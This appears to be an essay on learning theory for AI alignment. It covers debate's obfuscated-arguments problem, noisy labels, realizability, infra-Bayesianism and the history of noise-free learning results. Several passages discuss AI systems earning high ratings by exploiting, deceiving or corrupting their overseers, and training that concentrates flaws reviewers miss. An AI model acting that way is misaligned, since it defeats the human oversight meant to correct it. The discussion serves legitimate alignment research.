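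The obfuscated arguments problem in debate remains unsolved even with a perfect judge, but researchers discovered it through experiments with people. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving says it came from experiments Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people debated physics questions before a judge who didn't know the answers. One winning strategy was to make a complicated false argument whose flaw neither debater could locate. Irving says a theoretical model of this is easy to write down. Theorists could have found the problem without the experiments, by assuming a perfect judge and debaters of limited ability.

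### Theorems as a guide to practice

Resolution plans to bring real training as close as possible to the conditions of its theorems, even if it never meets them exactly. Its founders admit that their theories and proofs will be toy models, so there would be more experiments to run even after a formal proof. Irving hopes to show AI companies that one algorithm overcomes a particular obstacle and another does not.

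In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of intelligent agents, compares proofs of alignment to security proofs in cryptography. A proof that a design is aligned would reduce the question of its safety to whether the proof's assumptions hold in practice. They might not, just as the assumptions behind a provably secure protocol fail when someone uses their birthday as a password.

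The comparisons Irving has in mind can rest on false assumptions as long as the better algorithm remains better in practice. But assuming perfect labels often reverses the ranking. In the earlier search for a threshold, asking each question five times only wastes labels if they are perfect, but makes the search far more reliable if errors are random. The ranking of the two algorithms for learning conjunctions, one that relies on single labels and one that counts frequencies, reverses in the same way.

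In both cases, the best method with perfect labels is efficient because it treats every label as certain. Researchers who look for the most efficient methods under perfect labels will therefore tend to find ones that are fragile to noise. They could reduce this risk by preferring methods that don't rely on any single label, such as those based on statistical queries, even when that caution seems wasteful with perfect labels.

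### Human error as the main problem

Yudkowsky objects to learning from human feedback because he thinks the best predictor of people's ratings includes a model of the people. Such a predictor gives higher scores to outputs that exploit their errors. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that perfectly learning and maximising human ratings would kill the people who give them. He attributes this to the ratings themselves, so a better learning algorithm would not help. If he is right, a theory that assumes perfect labels leaves out the errors that make ratings dangerous to optimise.

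Steinhardt and Evans raise a related concern about inferring goals from behaviour. Machine learning is good at predicting observable signals but less helpful for inferring hidden quantities correctly. One problem they discuss is that researchers may have only short-term data about each person. Suppose an app records that someone watches one more episode every night, but not that they regret it in the morning. The clicks would be the same whether the person values the episode more than sleep or can't stop watching. Perfect labels would show which explanation is right only because they would report the person's values directly, which is the information the app lacks.

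Another argument is that training changes which errors remain. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, training AI agents to win human approval concentrates their errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the obvious flaws in an agent's reports and 10% of the subtle ones. If each round of training produces the same mix of flaws that got past reviewers in the previous round, the ratio of subtle to obvious flaws grows ninefold each round.

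| Round | Reports with obvious flaws | Reports with subtle flaws | Share the reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 82% |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 3 | 10 | 90 | 18% |

The reviewers are as good in the third round as in the first. Irving gives a similar example from the board game Go. A program trained only to beat one fixed, weak opponent learns tricks that work on that opponent but loses badly to strong players.

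This makes it hard to design a training method for perfect labels and correct for errors later, because training can change the error rate, as it did for Wen and colleagues' evaluators. It also weakens the reply that a good enough method would have a margin for error, since training can use up that margin.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* makes a simplifying assumption of its own, that the AI agents are not deliberately sabotaging the research. It does this to show that flawed human judgment could be disastrous by itself. Both sides therefore accept removing one difficulty to study another, but they disagree about which to remove first. The paper also criticises debate and similar proposals for assuming that a human can judge each subtask correctly, but it does not reject them. Breaking up a task still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

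### Dropping realizability from the start

Kosoy objects to a different assumption, realizability, which is that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly true. An agent can only plan with hypotheses simple enough to compute. The real world contains the agent itself and other agents as complex as it is, so every hypothesis it can use will be false in some respect, and better labels don't change that. For example, if Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice the same way, the simulation never ends. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that even where realizability might hold, it can be difficult to verify.

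Some guarantees hold without realizability, the assumption that one of the learner's hypotheses is true. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that a Bayesian learner's predictions still have bounded loss, but that existing proofs that its *actions* are good require realizability. If a hypothesis starts with probability *w*, the learner's total log loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most ln(1/*w*). With a million equally likely hypotheses, the excess is at most 13.8, no matter how many predictions the learner makes.

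Doing nearly as well as the best hypothesis is little help if all the hypotheses are bad. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates this with a learner who assumes that a coin has some fixed bias. If heads and tails simply alternate, the learner settles on 50%, which is wrong but reasonable. If the sequence is instead one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the learner ends each run by giving a probability of about two thirds to the side that will not appear at all in the next run. Its forecasts swing back and forth forever, even though it does about as well as the best fixed bias.

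In another example from the same post, a betting opponent, Omega, has two yes-or-no questions and asks Bob one of them. Bob thinks each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. He wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. All of his hypotheses treat Omega's choice of question as unrelated to his own mistakes, so he expects to gain 5 cents on average. But Omega can predict both the truth and Bob's replies, and asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. He is in the position of a debate judge whose opponent picks the question.

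Kosoy's alternative, *infra-Bayesianism*, replaces each probability distribution with a set of distributions and judges an action by its worst expected result in the set. An agent that includes Omega's possible tricks in the set declines the bet. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, apply the idea to *bandits*, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees the outcome. Each hypothesis describes the environment only partly, and an adversary may decide the rest. For example, the true hypothesis might be that option A gives a reward between 0.6 and 0.7 and option B gives one between 0 and 1. The learner then succeeds if it averages about 0.6, the highest average it can guarantee, even if B would have given 1 every time.

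For one linear class of such problems, Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm whose total shortfall over *T* rounds grows roughly like √*T*. Several small generalisations are NP-hard. Their approach still requires the class to contain a true, though possibly partial, hypothesis, and the learner must see each outcome and know the formula that turns outcomes into rewards. If the outcome is an overseer's rating and the reward is that rating, the guarantee is about ratings, just as an agnostic guarantee is about the labels as given.

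One reader of the post on Bayesianism questioned whether an agent must be able to compute its hypotheses. Suppose an unknown function gives either the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other, or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are hard to compute in general, but a learner can identify the function by asking for its value on ten fully connected points, which is 10 for the first and 1 for the second. Someone replied in the comments that such cases are contrived, and that nobody is likely to find a learnable class that includes an exact description of the universe. That seems right, but it shows only that realizability is false, and false assumptions can still be useful.

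Giving up realizability has drawbacks. *Practical, Provably-Correct Interactive Learning in the Realizable Setting* (2021) proves that when some hypothesis is true, every agnostic algorithm for active classification does worse than necessary on some problems. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the general guarantees that researchers can currently prove for infra-Bayesian agents "pretty weak", but says the theory may be getting closer to the real question.

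Although they criticize realizability, Kosoy and Pathak also find a noise-free case useful for explaining their algorithm. Without noise, each observation could reveal a new direction of the unknown set of possibilities exactly, so the learner would only have to collect directions. With noise, the learner repeats each choice many times, averages the outcomes and gradually enlarges an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that represents what it has learned.

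### The order of discovery in learning theory

The history of learning theory only partly supports starting with perfect labels, because noise-free results did not always come first. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved uniform convergence for suitable classes of events. Their theorem covers arbitrary labels, because "this rule disagrees with the label" is such an event whatever process produced the label. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* notes that bounds of this kind depend only on the hypothesis class and assume nothing about the distribution of the data. Valiant's noise-free model came in 1984, and the theory of how many labels a learner needs in it borrowed from this more general work. In 1989 Blumer and colleagues used the VC dimension to work out which classes are learnable in Valiant's model.

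Valiant's main addition was to require that the learner run efficiently, and work on efficient learning began without noise. Valiant considered malicious errors a year later. In 1988 Angluin and Laird showed that under random noise, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels still works with a moderate number of labels, though finding that rule can be computationally hard. Haussler's 1992 paper dropped the assumption of a true rule by returning to uniform convergence, and Kearns introduced statistical queries in 1993.

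This difference makes sense because we can treat a wrong label as one more event with a probability when working out how many labels are needed, while designing a fast algorithm means finding structure to exploit. A few wrong labels can destroy that structure, as they do for parity functions.

When noise-free work did come first, the wait for results with errors varied widely.

| Starting point | Later result that allowed errors | Years between |
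|---|---|---|
| "Knows what it knows" learning, 2008 | agnostic version, 2011 | 3 |
| Valiant's model, 1984 | Angluin and Laird on random noise, 1988 | 4 |
| Debate, 2018 | debate with a judge who answers unpredictably, 2023 | 5 |
| Littlestone's theory of online learning, 1988 | agnostic version for infinite classes, 2009 | 21 |
| Sloan's question about bounded noise, 1988 | efficient algorithm for halfspaces, 2019 | 31 |

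Irving's best guess is that superintelligence will arrive within two to three years. If he is right and research continues at its historical pace, postponed work on noise might not be finished in time. AI systems may speed up the research. They are already proving major theorems, and Irving expects theory to be easier to automate than experiments because a computer can check a proof. But Resolution's founders suspect that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they think current models are worse at this than the best human researchers. Much of the progress on noise consisted of new definitions, such as bounded noise, the agnostic setting and statistical queries.

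The published record is also a selected sample. Suppose researchers have proved 100 noise-free results, extended 20 of them to noisy labels, and shown that 10 cannot be extended. They never tried the other 70, or tried and had nothing to publish. The published success rate would be two thirds, while the true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 90%. Researchers also choose kinds of noise that they can prove theorems about, which helps explain why they have studied random noise so thoroughly. Selection can also make failures look more common than they are, because a surprising counterexample is publishable even if nothing like it occurs in practice.

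### Differences between label noise and an overseer's mistakes

In the textbook model, every question has a correct label that the overseer sometimes fails to give. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes many alignment tasks as fuzzy, meaning they lack clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree. An example is judging what an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model shows about a much more capable one. Nobody has defined a perfect label for that question, so the overseer's error rate has no clear meaning. Researchers could define the correct answer as whatever a panel of experts would conclude after long study, but any guarantee would then depend on the quality of the panel's judgment.

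Textbook noise models also limit the share of labels that even an adversary can corrupt, and that limit holds whatever the learner does. Yudkowsky points out that an AI system can also earn high ratings by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the people who give them. The number of wrong labels then depends on the system's own behaviour and may exceed any limit set in advance. Assuming perfect labels in alignment therefore includes assuming that the system can't influence its overseer, which is usually a safe assumption in the textbook setting.

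*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) points out that ordinary PAC learning also assumes one fixed measure of loss and one fixed distribution of examples. Irving saw a change of task cause problems with Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind researchers had trained to answer factual questions. It was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After the researchers also trained it on poetry, it still avoided such statements in factual answers but was willing to write racist poems. Correct labels on the factual answers would not have specified how it should behave when writing poems.

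*Alignment via Generalization* proposes a version of PAC learning with a family of many *proxies*, each with its own loss, distribution of examples and acceptable level of loss. Sparrow's factual questions and its poems could be two proxies. The goal is to find how many proxies a learner has to see before it does well on the rest of the family. The guarantee still depends on how well the whole family represents what the developers want, so someone has to specify meaningful requirements.

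Finally, most learning theory assumes the learner can recover from its mistakes. Kosoy calls an irreversible bad outcome a *trap*. Suppose that in one possible world, action A leads to a reward of 1 forever and action B to 0 forever, while in another world the rewards are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which world it is in has to choose before it sees any reward. Whatever it picks, it loses everything in one of the two worlds, even though every reward it sees is correct. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that deploying a misaligned system could be a mistake of this kind. Later experiments corrected nineteenth-century physicists' belief that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.
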